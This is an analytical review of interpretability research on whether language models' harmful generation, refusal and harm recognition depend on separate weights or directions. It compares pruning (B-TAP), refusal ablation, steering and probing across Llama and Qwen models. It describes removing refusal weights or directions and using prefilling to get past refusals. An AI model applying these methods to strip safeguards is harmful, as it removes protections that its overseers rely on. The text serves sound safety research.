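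McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and factual recall, so it is uncertain how much backups take over when someone deletes scattered single weights. Researchers could test this by recomputing the importance scores on benign text after deleting S. If backups have taken over, some weights that used to score low should now score high, and deleting those too should cause a sudden loss of benign ability. If the scores barely change, the model probably never relied on S for benign text.

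### Finding a place and changing a behaviour

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether finding where a model does something helps to change what it does. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, could complete correctly.

They located each fact with Causal Tracing. This method scrambles the model's representation of the subject, for example "Paris" in "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer produces "France". It then restores the original internal signals at one group of neighbouring layers and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those signals carry the fact. They edited the facts with ROME, which alters one MLP matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

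Edits did not reliably work best where tracing found the fact. They succeeded at nearly every layer the researchers tried, including layers where tracing had found little. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 percent. Tracing predicted success somewhat better when the researchers redesigned the editing task to resemble the tracing procedure, but the choice of layer remained a much better predictor.

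Hase and colleagues conclude that successfully changing a behaviour at some location does not show that the location is necessary or the best one, or that the same change couldn't be made elsewhere. This applies directly to pruning. Subramanian and colleagues found that training only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B, which they treat as super weights, reduced its ARC-Easy accuracy from about 61 percent to 26 percent. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the MLP matrices where most super weights lie raised it to 64 percent. So weights whose removal does great damage can still be poor choices for training.

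This objection applies less to B-TAP than it did to ROME. Causal Tracing restores signals and ROME rewrites weights, which are different operations, whereas B-TAP estimates the effect of deleting weights and then deletes them. Its scores also seem to predict the size of the effect at least roughly, a relationship that Hase and colleagues did not find for tracing.

It is harder to show that S is the only set of weights whose removal has this effect. Researchers could exclude the weights in S from B-TAP and search, with new cut-offs, for a different set that reduces harmful answers as much without damaging benign abilities more. If they found several such sets with no weights in common, S would be one of many good places to intervene. If a thorough search found none, the claim that harmful generation depends on S in particular would be much stronger.

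### Deletion can also teach

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that deleting weights can improve a model's performance on new tasks, not only take abilities away. Its method, Deletion Tuning, learns which weights to set to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The method applies to one of the three MLP matrices in each layer. Each weight in that matrix gets a trainable number, and training gradually turns these numbers into decisions to keep or delete the weights.

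The results come close to those of full fine-tuning, which can change every weight:

| Model and test | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deletion Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, school mathematics | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen 7B, six mathematics tests | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen 30B, six mathematics tests | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

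Pruning removed fewer than 0.05 percent of the weights in every run on models with up to eight billion weights. In the three Llama models, average accuracy on six other benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, stayed within one percentage point of its value before pruning.

A tiny deletion that sharply changes one behaviour and leaves other abilities alone does not prove that a specialised part has been removed, because Lu and colleagues get the same pattern by teaching. A pruned model's harmful answers might get worse because the deletion has added a habit, such as refusing or wandering off the subject, while the model is still able to write harmful ones. This is an inference from Lu and colleagues' results, since they tested mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and tool use but not harmful requests.

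There are two reasons to doubt that B-TAP teaches in this way. Deletion Tuning removed at least 35 times as large a share of the Llama models' weights as B-TAP did, and chose which weights to remove over hundreds of training steps. When Lu and colleagues pruned with Wanda scores alone, without training, the best result for each model was within 2.4 points of the original.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. Wanda deletes weights that seem unimportant, whereas B-TAP aims at a particular behaviour, and its scores are closely related to mask training. Suppose each weight W has a multiplier m, which is 1 if the model keeps the weight and 0 if it doesn't. The loss then depends on m × W, and the slope of the loss with respect to m, when m is 1, is

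∂L/∂m = W × ∂L/∂W

This is B-TAP's importance score. B-TAP in effect takes one very large step of mask training toward making harmful answers less probable. One step is a crude way to teach a skill, but it might be enough to strengthen an existing tendency, such as an aligned model's tendency to refuse.

If pruning reduces harmful answers only by making models refuse, disabling refusal should bring those answers back. Orgad and colleagues found that harmfulness stayed low when they disabled refusal, and that the models often produced incoherent text instead. This is evidence that refusal isn't the full explanation, but pruning could still have given the models a habit of drifting off topic or stopping when the subject is harmful.

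StrongREJECT rates whole answers, so its scores can't show whether pruning mainly added a tendency to refuse or removed something the model needs to compose a harmful answer. A finer test would feed the pruned model a complete harmful answer, one token at a time, and record the probability it gives to each next token. If pruning mainly added a tendency to refuse, the probabilities should drop at the few points where an answer can turn into a refusal and stay nearly normal elsewhere. If it removed something the model needs to compose the answer, they should drop throughout.

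## Do different kinds of harm use the same weights?

Malware and hate speech could "share" weights in three senses:

- *Transfer*: deleting the weights found with malware answers also makes the model worse at writing hate speech.
- *Overlap*: B-TAP selects many of the same weights from malware answers as from hate speech.
- *A single concept*: the model represents both internally as cases of one thing, harm.

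Deleting the weights that generate malware might also damage a model's ability to generate hate speech, even if the two abilities have no weights in common, because the malware weights might feed signals to the hate-speech weights. A model might also use a single concept of harm to recognise harmful requests, but use different weights to generate each kind of harmful answer.

Orgad and colleagues measured transfer and overlap. Their April preprint described the weights as encoding "a unified concept of harmfulness", but neither measurement can establish that. Other researchers have looked for such a concept in activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers.

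### Deleting weights for one harm and testing another

To test, for example, whether the weights that support malware also support hate speech, the researchers first have Command A label every AdvBench request with all the categories that apply. They keep the requests labelled as malware but not as hate speech, and check by hand that none contain hate speech. They use answers to these requests to find which weights to delete, delete them, and then test the model on the hate-speech requests in HEx-PHI, excluding any that also involve malware.

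The filtering matters most for closely related categories. A request for malware that steals personal data, for example, belongs to both malware and privacy violation. If such requests stayed in, weights chosen for privacy violations could be mistaken for malware weights, and the effect of deleting them would appear to transfer to malware when it was limited to privacy violations.

The researchers exclude only requests that involve the category they are about to test. The malware requests used in the hate-speech test can still include some that involve privacy, and the set of "malware weights" changes a little with each test. The source category is therefore less pure than its name suggests, though this doesn't affect the result for the pair being tested.

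Five categories make 20 ordered pairs, because finding weights with malware requests and testing on hate speech counts separately from doing the reverse. The researchers ran a test only if filtering left at least 50 requests for finding weights, about an eighth of the 412 normally used, because pruning based on smaller samples often damaged the model's general abilities. A category with too few AdvBench requests can therefore be used for testing but not for finding weights.

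Deleting weights found with one kind of harm usually reduced other kinds too. For example, deleting those found with malware answers substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The April preprint reported this transfer between all pairs of categories, but the revised version reports it for almost all pairs.

A single exception would refute a "unified" mechanism but not a "shared" one, and it is hard to be sure that a single exception is real. With 150 test requests in five categories, each category has about 30. If the scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of about 0.4, the average of 30 has a standard error of about 0.07. That is large compared with Qwen2.5-14B's validation score with prefilling, which was only 0.17 even before pruning.

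Small samples can also exaggerate transfer. Scores averaged over 50 answers are noisier than scores averaged over 412, so B-TAP is more likely to delete weights that the model needs for writing in general. Deleting them would reduce every kind of harmful answer. The minimum of 50 reduces this risk, but each category's set of weights still needs its own check that the model kept its benign abilities, because a good result for the full set doesn't guarantee one for the smaller sets.

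### How much the selected weights overlap

The researchers measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common score 50/150, or 0.33, so a score can seem low even when the sets share half their weights.

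The index needs a baseline, because even random sets overlap slightly. Suppose a model has N weights and each random set contains a fraction s of them. Each set has sN weights, and a fraction s of those will also be in the other set, which makes s²N in common. The two sets together contain about 2sN, so

J ≈ s²N / 2sN = s/2

For the fractions of candidate weights that Orgad and colleagues chose, chance overlap is minute:

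| Model | Share of weights selected | Weights in each set | Expected in common by chance | Chance Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.004% | about 320,000 | about 13 | 0.00002 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.001% | about 140,000 | about 1.4 | 0.000005 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.0007% | about 224,000 | about 1.6 | 0.0000035 |

Almost any two real sets will have a higher index than these chance figures, because large weights tend to have high importance scores on any text. If B-TAP drew all its candidates from the largest 1 percent of weights, two otherwise random sets in Qwen2.5-14B would have an index of about 0.0005, a hundred times the figure in the table. In that case, a result above chance would show only that B-TAP tends to select large weights.

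The researchers therefore used a stricter baseline, the weights that B-TAP selects from answers to TriviaQA questions. In all three models, sets from two harmful categories consistently overlapped more with each other than with the trivia set, where the overlap was nearly zero. Large weights that matter for all text can't explain this difference, since they should have appeared in the trivia set too.

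Whether an overlap counts as large also depends on what it is compared with. Orgad and colleagues compared the weights behind four abilities (writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting that it is) and found no overlap index above 0.033. They reasonably call these sets largely disjoint, since at 0.033 two sets of equal size share about 6 percent of their weights. But the sets can still be related, because an index of 0.033 is more than 6,000 times the chance level for Qwen2.5-14B.

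Overlap is hard to interpret when two sets differ greatly in size. In Llama, the researchers disabled refusal with two methods, one of which deleted about 2,600 times as many weights as the other, and they report an overlap of 0.02 percent between the two sets. Even if the larger set contained every weight in the smaller one, the Jaccard index would be only about 0.04 percent. The reported figure therefore means that roughly half of the smaller set lies inside the larger if it is a Jaccard index, but almost none does if it is a share of the smaller set.

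Damage can spread between sets of weights that hardly overlap, as happened with the trivia weights. When the researchers used B-TAP to delete weights for factual recall, harmful answers got worse roughly in step with factual accuracy. Deleting harmful-generation weights damaged factual recall much less. Writing a harmful answer evidently depends on much of what factual recall depends on, even though the top-ranked weights for the two differ. So if deleting the weights for malware also weakens hate speech, or the reverse, that alone is weak evidence that the two share weights. The measured overlap between their weights is additional evidence.

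A more direct experiment would split the malware weights into those that B-TAP also selects for hate speech and those that it selects only for malware. If the shared weights cause the transfer, deleting only those should reduce both malware and hate speech, while deleting an equal number of the malware-only weights should reduce malware but leave hate speech mostly unchanged.

### What else harmful answers have in common

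Many harmful answers of different kinds share a format that has little to do with harm. They are long, open by agreeing to help and continue in numbered steps. B-TAP could have found weights for this format, and the comparison with short trivia answers can't rule that out.

Two results count against the format explanation. Deleting malware weights also reduced hate speech and adult stories, which are not usually lists of steps. Pruned models still answer ordinary open-ended instructions, which they would probably be unable to do if they had lost the general ability to agree and give a structured answer. But those test instructions come from Alpaca, the same collection B-TAP uses to choose which weights to protect, so the method should do best on them.

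The protection removes the top-ranked Alpaca weights from the harmful set, so the lack of overlap between the two isn't a finding about the model. Removing them will also tend to lower the harmful set's overlap with any other benign text that uses the same weights as Alpaca, including trivia.

A better control would use benign answers similar in length and structure to the harmful ones. Researchers could have the refusal-ablated model write such answers to several hundred how-to requests, on subjects such as bicycle repair, from a collection other than Alpaca. They could then run B-TAP on these answers and compare the weights with those for malware, both before and after subtracting the protected set. If the weights for the how-to answers overlapped with the malware weights as much as the hate-speech weights do, format would be the likely explanation. If the overlap were close to the level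 for trivia even before the subtraction, format could be ruled out.

Refusal is a more serious alternative explanation. Aligned models decline requests for malware and hate speech in much the same words, so pruning that strengthened refusal would reduce both at once. Prefilling doesn't fully prevent this, because a model can begin to comply and then refuse. With prefilling, Llama's rate of refusals and warnings on AdvBench requests rose from 35 percent to about 60 percent after pruning.

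The importance score may favour weights connected with refusal. It depends on the gradient of the loss, and tokens to which the model already assigns high probability contribute little to that gradient. The intact model would often refuse these requests, so it assigns low probability to the opening words of a compliant answer, and those few words have a disproportionate effect on the score. They are also much the same for every kind of harm. This effect is inferred from the formula, and an experiment could check how much it matters by leaving the first ten or twenty tokens out of the loss and recomputing the scores. If the overlap between categories fell sharply, much of it would be due to weights involved in the step from refusing to complying.

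The refusal-ablation results count against refusal as the explanation for transfer, but they come from weights chosen using all the categories together. Ruling it out requires the same result for each pair of categories, with refusal disabled and the weights chosen using one category alone.

Some pruned models refused many harmless questions about personal finance or added apologies to their answers. This suggests that the shared weights respond to subjects that models have learned to treat with caution, whether or not a request is harmful. Models learn to refuse some requests about money, such as those about insider trading. In the tests by Orgad and colleagues, Llama refused 2.3 percent of the harmless finance questions before pruning and 70.1 percent afterwards. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but 73 percent of the 14-billion-weight model's answers now contained an apology.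 If the shared weights concerned harm alone, pruning should not have affected the responses to these questions. Including harmless questions about money, medicines and computer security in the benign control could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Is there one internal concept of harm?

Researchers who study activations often describe a concept as a direction. For harmfulness, they average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless requests, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a list of numbers that gives the direction from harmless to harmful, and they can score a new request by how far its activations lie along it.

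One such direction can separate harmful requests from harmless ones very well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 models from four families, using single requests in English. The best single direction had a mean AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 98 percent of the time on average. With the threshold set to flag only 1 percent of harmless requests, it caught 80 percent of the harmful ones.

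The 12 models included base models, which have had only pretraining, and "abliterated" models, which have had refusal removed. An average of 0.98 would be impossible if the base models had done badly as a group, so models seem to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without any training in refusal. Orgad and colleagues suspect that alignment training made different harms share weights. This result doesn't contradict them, because they are talking about the weights that generate the answers.

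A direction that detects every kind of harm may still be a mixture of separate concepts. Suppose a model represents 11 kinds of harm along 11 perpendicular directions of equal length. Their average has a cosine similarity of about 0.30 with each of them, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the activations are not too noisy, this average could detect all 11 kinds. A fairer test would be to find the direction using ten kinds of harm and check whether it detects the eleventh, as the transfer experiment does with weights.

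The results are more mixed when each category is examined separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each category of harm and measured its average cosine similarity to the others. The directions differed in every model, and more so in Qwen2 and Llama 3 than in older models. The researchers suggest that more capable models may distinguish more finely between harms. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, for many subcategories of harm. The probe directions occupied only a few dimensions, and one direction dominated. Steering a model by adding this dominant direction to its activations nearly eliminated harmful responses to a set of jailbreaks and made the model slightly less useful.

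These findings are compatible, because researchers could emphasise either the large part that two directions share or the clear difference between them. For example, if two directions of length 1 share a part of length 0.8, and each also has a perpendicular part of length 0.6 specific to its category, their cosine similarity is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

Some of the common part may come from the method, because subtracting the same harmless average from every category builds that average into every direction. If the averages for two categories and the harmless group are all perpendicular and equally long, the categories have nothing in common, yet their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. The similarity expected between unrelated categories can therefore be far above zero for activations, whereas the overlap expected between unrelated sets of weights is tiny. Comparing each category with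 a different group of harmless requests would remove this artefact.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied 11 categories of risk in three instruction-tuned models. They removed the component along the general harm direction from each category's direction, then steered the models with what was left, the category residual. The residual still carried harmfulness for some categories but not others, and the split was much the same in all three models. Whether a residual made a model refuse also varied by category, but that pattern depended more on the model.

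Steering with the residuals also moved activations in later layers closer to the general harm direction, even though the residuals were perpendicular to it at every layer. This may mean that models first represent what kind of harm a request involves and then convert this into a more general signal.

Individual features are harder to interpret. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, a 2025 study of refusal, most of the features linked to refusal in a Llama model responded to dangerous or sensitive topics, often along with other types of harm. But the study counted any response above zero, and when three people labelled the same features from their descriptions and example texts, their majority labels matched the activation-based ones only 13.42 percent of the time. With so little agreement, the labels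 are weak evidence about which harms share features.

The activation studies provide reasonable evidence that models have both a general signal of harm and category-specific ones. But these studies mostly concern how a model processes a request, while the weights that B-TAP deletes affect the response it generates. Pruned models can still mostly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so whatever concept of harm they use to do this must largely survive the deletion.

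## Refusal and harmful generation use different weights

Researchers were looking for the mechanism behind refusal in language models about two years before Orgad and colleagues looked for the one behind harmful generation. The early results on refusal suggested that its mechanism was small and simple, which fitted the suspicion that alignment training changes models only superficially.

### From one refusal direction to several

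Wei and colleagues found that intact Llama-2 models refused every harmful request in the plain test. With the 3 percent of weights critical for safety removed, the models refused fewer than 10 percent of the requests but did almost as well as before on benign benchmarks. The researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse, so some of the answers may have been useless to an attacker.

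The same researchers also divided the models' weight matrices into simple patterns, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. The smallest number of patterns that add up to a matrix is its rank, and each pattern usually contributes a little to every weight in the matrix. The researchers found that about 2.5 percent of these patterns were critical for safety.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied activations instead of weights and found one direction that controlled refusal. Changing a model's activations along this direction could cancel refusals or make the model refuse harmless requests.

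Later work suggests that more than one direction can cause refusal. Researchers had usually taken the refusal direction from the last token a model reads before it answers, and often assumed that it also represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request, which comes slightly earlier because some markup follows the request. This direction differed from the refusal direction, but steering models along it also made them refuse harmless requests. Steering along the category residuals that Park and colleagues studied in 2026 sometimes had the same effect.

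Refusal is therefore multidimensional in that changes along several directions can trigger it, but these changes may all act through a single final step. A harmfulness signal might cause refusal by changing activations along the refusal direction a few layers later, in which case Arditi and colleagues would be right about that final step. An experimenter could test this by steering along the harmfulness direction while holding activations along the refusal direction at their normal value. Any refusals that still occurred would have to be caused by something other than a change along the refusal direction.

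### Impairing one ability and sparing the other

None of this work shows whether refusal and harmful generation depend on the same weights. Orgad and colleagues tested this by looking for a double dissociation. They deleted harmful-generation weights from one copy of a model and refusal weights from another, then measured both abilities in each copy. They chose the refusal weights once with Wei and colleagues' 2024 method and once with a variant of B-TAP that deletes far fewer weights.

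| Model | Weights deleted | Harmfulness score | Prefilling? | Plain harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0.55 | Yes | 85% |
| | Harmful generation | 0.04 | Yes | 99% |
| | Refusal, 2024 method | 0.78 | No | 11% |
| | Refusal, B-TAP variant | 0.73 | No | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 0.17 | Yes | 100% |
| | Harmful generation | 0.00 | Yes | 100% |
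| | Refusal, 2024 method | 0.64 | No | 19% |
| | Refusal, B-TAP variant | 0.78 | No | 4% |

Deleting the harmful-generation weights nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models still refused requests. Most refusals stopped when the refusal weights were deleted instead, and the models kept writing harmful answers.

The harmfulness scores come from two different tests, because only the models that still refuse need prefilling. Even with prefilling, the intact Qwen model refused or added warnings 87 percent of the time, so its score of 0.17 is a poor measure of what it could write. The rise to 0.64 or 0.78 after deleting refusal weights means that the deletion did little damage to the model's ability to write harmful answers, not that it improved that ability.

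The other half of the dissociation is less clear-cut, because models with damaged harmful generation could still refuse but did so too often. They even refused requests that only asked them to explain why something was harmful. In a textbook double dissociation, damaging one ability leaves the other roughly unchanged. Here, damaging harmful generation increased refusals, and damaging refusal increased harmful answers.

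The single-number model described earlier would produce this seesaw pattern, with some weights raising a tendency to refuse and others lowering it. The refusal weights from the B-TAP variant fit that explanation particularly well because they suppress harmful answers.

The best evidence against the idea that deleting harmful-generation weights works by strengthening refusal is that it also works in models whose refusal is disabled. When these models were given the start of an answer, the deletion roughly halved Llama's harmfulness score and left Qwen2.5-14B's at only 0.13. The table shows that some refusal survives the disabling, and the deletion could strengthen what is left. But Orgad and colleagues report that the scores stayed low in these models without explicit refusals.

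Ordinary B-TAP did not properly remove refusal when the researchers applied it to the text of refusals, which is why they needed the variant. The weights that most support the words of a refusal are evidently not the ones whose deletion stops a model from refusing, possibly because the model has many other ways to produce a stock phrase. So when B-TAP fails to isolate an ability, as it did with factual recall, the ability may still have weights of its own that a different selection rule would find.

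### What the overlap figure adds

Orgad and colleagues found little overlap between the weights for different abilities, with no Jaccard index above 0.033, but this result is less informative about refusal and harmful generation than it looks.

By definition, the refusal set from the B-TAP variant can't share any weights with the harmful-generation set. Each weight has only one average score on the harmful answers, and the two sets require scores of opposite sign.

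The refusal set from the 2024 method is about 2,600 times as large as the harmful-generation set, so their Jaccard index would be tiny even if the refusal set contained every harmful-generation weight. A better measure would be the share of harmful-generation weights that are also in the refusal set. If harmful-generation weights make up 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model, the refusal set makes up 1.3 to 2.6 percent, and chance alone would put that same percentage of harmful-generation weights in it. A much higher share would mean that the two abilities have weights in common.

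The deletion experiment limits how high that share could be. Llama still scored 0.78 for harmfulness after losing the entire larger set. If that set had contained most of the weights that harmful generation needs, the model should have lost that ability along with refusal. This assumes that the weights matter as much in a model without refusal, and the results with refusal disabled suggest that they do. The claim that the two abilities use different weights therefore depends mainly on what the models could still do after the deletion, and only slightly on the overlap.

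### Where in the model the weights act

People often describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. If so, the computation should pass through one place, and deleting the refusal weights in a few neighbouring layers should work as well as deleting them in every layer. Orgad and colleagues tested this for both refusal and harmful generation. They decided in advance to count a behaviour as localised if deleting weights in at most a quarter of the layers gave a score within 0.05 of the full effect.

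The researchers first split the layers into two halves and deleted the selected weights in one half at a time. If one half was enough, they split it again, continued until neither part was enough, and then trimmed single layers from both ends. If neither half was enough, the critical layers might straddle the middle, so they tried every run of consecutive layers half as long as the model. Llama has 32 layers and therefore 17 such runs. If one of these worked, they searched inside it for a run a quarter as long as the model.

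To test refusal, the researchers used the weights from the 2024 method and sent the models plain harmful requests, so a high score means that the models no longer refuse. To test harmful generation, they disabled refusal and used prefilling, so a low score means that the models' ability to generate harmful content is impaired.

| Model | Layers | Refusal weights, all layers | Refusal weights, shortest sufficient range | Harmful-generation weights, all layers | Harmful-generation weights, best half-length range |
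|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 0.69 | 0.72 (5 layers, 16%) | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 0.67 | 0.72 (6 layers, 12%) | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 0.66 | 0.69 (7 layers, 11%) | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Five to seven consecutive layers reproduced the full effect on refusal in every model. These layers lay between roughly the middle third and the upper half of the network. Arditi and colleagues had also found that refusal depends on intermediate layers.

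Unlike refusal, harmful generation could not be suppressed by deleting the relevant weights in only a short range of layers. In Llama, deleting them in a range of 16 layers was enough, but deleting them in the best range of eight lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the two Qwen models, no range of up to half the network's layers was enough.

Pruning only Llama's first 16 layers lowered the score to 0.41, just missing the cut-off of 0.40, while pruning only its last 16 had no effect. Most of pruning's effect on Llama therefore comes from the first half of the network, although no short range of layers there accounts for it.

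In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, deleting the weights in the first half of the network gave a score of 0.70, and deleting those in the second half gave 0.63, so neither deletion had much effect alone. Deleting both gave 0.13. The effects aren't additive, as would happen if each half could largely compensate for damage to the other. An ability can therefore fail the test for localisation either because it needs many layers to work together or because it has substitutes in different parts of the network, and the search can't distinguish between the two.

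Orgad and colleagues also conclude from the search that pruning does not cut a single step in the process of producing a harmful answer. If it did, deleting weights only in the short range of layers containing that step would have been enough.

Random variation has a limited effect on this conclusion. The tolerance of 0.05 is about one standard error for a test of 150 requests, and testing many ranges gives each model many chances to pass by luck. This makes Llama's one success at half length slightly doubtful, but it makes the failures more convincing, because 25 and 33 half-length ranges were tested in the Qwen models and none passed.

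The number of deleted weights is a bigger worry. A quarter of the layers contains only some of the harmful-generation weights, so a short range might fail because it deletes too few weights, regardless of which layers it covers. This problem barely affects the refusal search, because there are so many more refusal weights. If they are spread fairly evenly, five of Llama's 32 layers contain about 400 times as many refusal weights as there are harmful-generation weights in the whole model.

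Two experiments would make the comparison fairer. One would repeat the refusal search with the much smaller set from the B-TAP variant. The other would delete the harmful-generation weights in a quarter of the layers from one copy of the model, and the same number of weights, chosen at random from the full set, from another copy. If both copies wrote harmful answers equally well, the shortfall would be due to the number of weights deleted rather than their location.

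The current results give good reason to distinguish "sparse" from "localised". Harmful generation depends on a very sparse set of weights that takes effect across at least half of the network. The refusal weights found in the search are thousands of times more numerous, but a few layers are enough for their effect.

### Separate directions don't require separate weights

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which sounds much like the double dissociation. They studied Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with seven or eight billion weights, and relied on cases where a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one, such as a question about killing the lights in a room.

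The researchers first averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored each awkward case by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here h is the list of activations for the new request, the two μ terms are the averages, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score groups the request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative score groups it with the accepted harmless ones.

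Cases where harmfulness and refusal didn't match grouped mostly by harmfulness at the last token of the request, but by whether the model refused at the last token before the answer. The grouping by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama-2. This is compatible with the layer search, since a signal can be present well before the layers where damaging it stops a model from refusing.

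Grouping activations provides only correlational evidence, so the researchers designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No". If both directions only made the model more inclined to refuse, they should have had the same effect.

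The study of the harmfulness direction separates judging that a request is harmful from declining to answer it, while Orgad and colleagues separate declining to answer from being able to write the answer. The two studies support a similar picture, but neither replicates the other. The harmfulness direction concerns the model's reading of a request, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the activation counterpart of the harmful-generation weights.

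Separate directions in activations also don't imply separate weights. Take a matrix with four weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | −1 |

An input of (1, 1) produces an output of (2, 0), and an input of (1, −1) produces (0, 2). The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, yet both calculations use all four weights. Deleting the top-left weight changes both outputs, to (1, 0) and (−1, 2). Similarly, a model could keep harmfulness and refusal perfectly separate in its activations and still have no weight that serves only one of them. Conversely, two different weights can contribute to the same output.

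### A study that finds no separate safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict much of this. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, a study of fine-tuning, they found no subspace of the weights that cleanly separated safety from a model's general abilities. A subspace here is all the changes to a matrix that can be made by combining a limited set of patterns, like those in the 2024 work on ranks.

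A set of individual weights and a subspace of this kind can be very different. Suppose B-TAP deletes 100 weights of equal size from one matrix, and no two of them share a row or a column. Writing that change as a sum of patterns takes 100 equally important ones, so the best ten would capture only a tenth of it. Scattered weights could therefore matter a great deal for one behaviour even in a model with no separate subspace for it. Conversely, a single pattern in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can spread a behaviour over nearly 17 million weights, each contributing too little for B-TAP to select it.

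The studies also examine different behaviour. Safety in this sense mostly means refusing harmful requests, while Orgad and colleagues' central claim concerns the ability to write harmful answers once the model no longer refuses. A model's weights for refusal could be thoroughly mixed with those for its general abilities even if its weights for harmful generation were separable.

B-TAP does not show a clean separation either. By the estimate given earlier, it spared at least three quarters of Llama's leading candidates for deletion because they also mattered for following benign instructions. The abilities can be mostly entangled and still leave some weights that are useful to delete.

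The sharper disagreement is with Wei and colleagues, who did isolate patterns within matrices that were critical for safety. They took the patterns that mattered for refusing and removed whatever these had in common with the patterns for general instructions. That method can find a remainder that a model needs in order to refuse, even when most of what supports refusal also supports everything else, so it can't show that safety as a whole occupies its own subspace. They also worked only with Llama-2, so the disagreement could partly be due to differences between models.

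Refusal can depend on a small, identifiable part of an aligned model, and removing those weights may stop the model refusing. Fine-tuning can have the same effect by changing other weights, and Wei and colleagues found that protecting the safety-critical weights gave little defence against it.

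## Recognising and explaining harm without producing it

Models that have lost their harmful-generation weights can still refuse harmful requests, but they could do that without being able to explain what is wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues therefore also tested whether pruned models could recognise harmful requests and explain the harm. This matters in practice because content moderators need a model that can do both, but do not need one that can write harmful material.

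### Two tests of understanding

Detection is the ability to judge whether a request is harmful. The researchers put a yes-or-no question in front of harmful requests from AdvBench and in front of benign counterparts that they had generated. The score is

D = ½ × (share of harmful requests answered "yes" + share of benign requests answered "no")

A perfect model scores 1. A model that can't tell the two kinds of request apart will score about 0.5. For example, one that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores 0.5.

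Explanation is the ability to say why a request is harmful. The researchers ask the model to analyse the harm, and Command A rates the analysis from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity and coverage of the risks. It doesn't rate refusals.

That last rule became a problem after pruning, because the models refused almost every explanation prompt. Llama's refusal rate on these prompts rose from 50 to 100 percent and Qwen2.5-14B's from 1 to 99 percent. On the detection questions, Qwen's refusal rate rose from 0 to 91 percent and Llama's from 2 to 18 percent.

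To get past these refusals, the researchers wrote the opening words of the answers for both the pruned and intact models. They used a neutral phrase for detection and the first ten tokens of an expected answer for explanation. The scores therefore measure what a model can do when given those opening words. Without them, the pruned Llama model would refuse to tell a user why a request was harmful.

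### What pruning harmful generation does to understanding

All the scores in this table come from tests with prefilling:

| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful generation (0 to 1) | Explanation (1 to 5) | Harmful requests called harmful | Benign requests called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 0.55 | 4.6 | 99% | 2% |
| | Harmful generation | 0.04 | 4.18 | 100% | 32% |
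| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | None | 0.17 | 5.0 | 99% | 0% |
| | Harmful generation | 0.00 | 3.9 | 90% | 8% |

Both models kept most of their ability to explain harm while losing nearly all of their ability to produce it. The April preprint described detection and explanation as nearly fully retained, which is generous. The lowest possible explanation score is 1, so Qwen's drop from 5.0 to 3.9 is more than a quarter of the way to the minimum. Llama's score dropped about an eighth of the way.

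The detection score fell from 0.985 to 0.84 in Llama and from 0.995 to 0.89 in Qwen. These drops understate the loss, because a model that could not detect harm would still score about 0.5. Relative to that baseline, Llama lost about 30 percent of its ability to tell harmful requests from benign ones, and Qwen lost about 21 percent.

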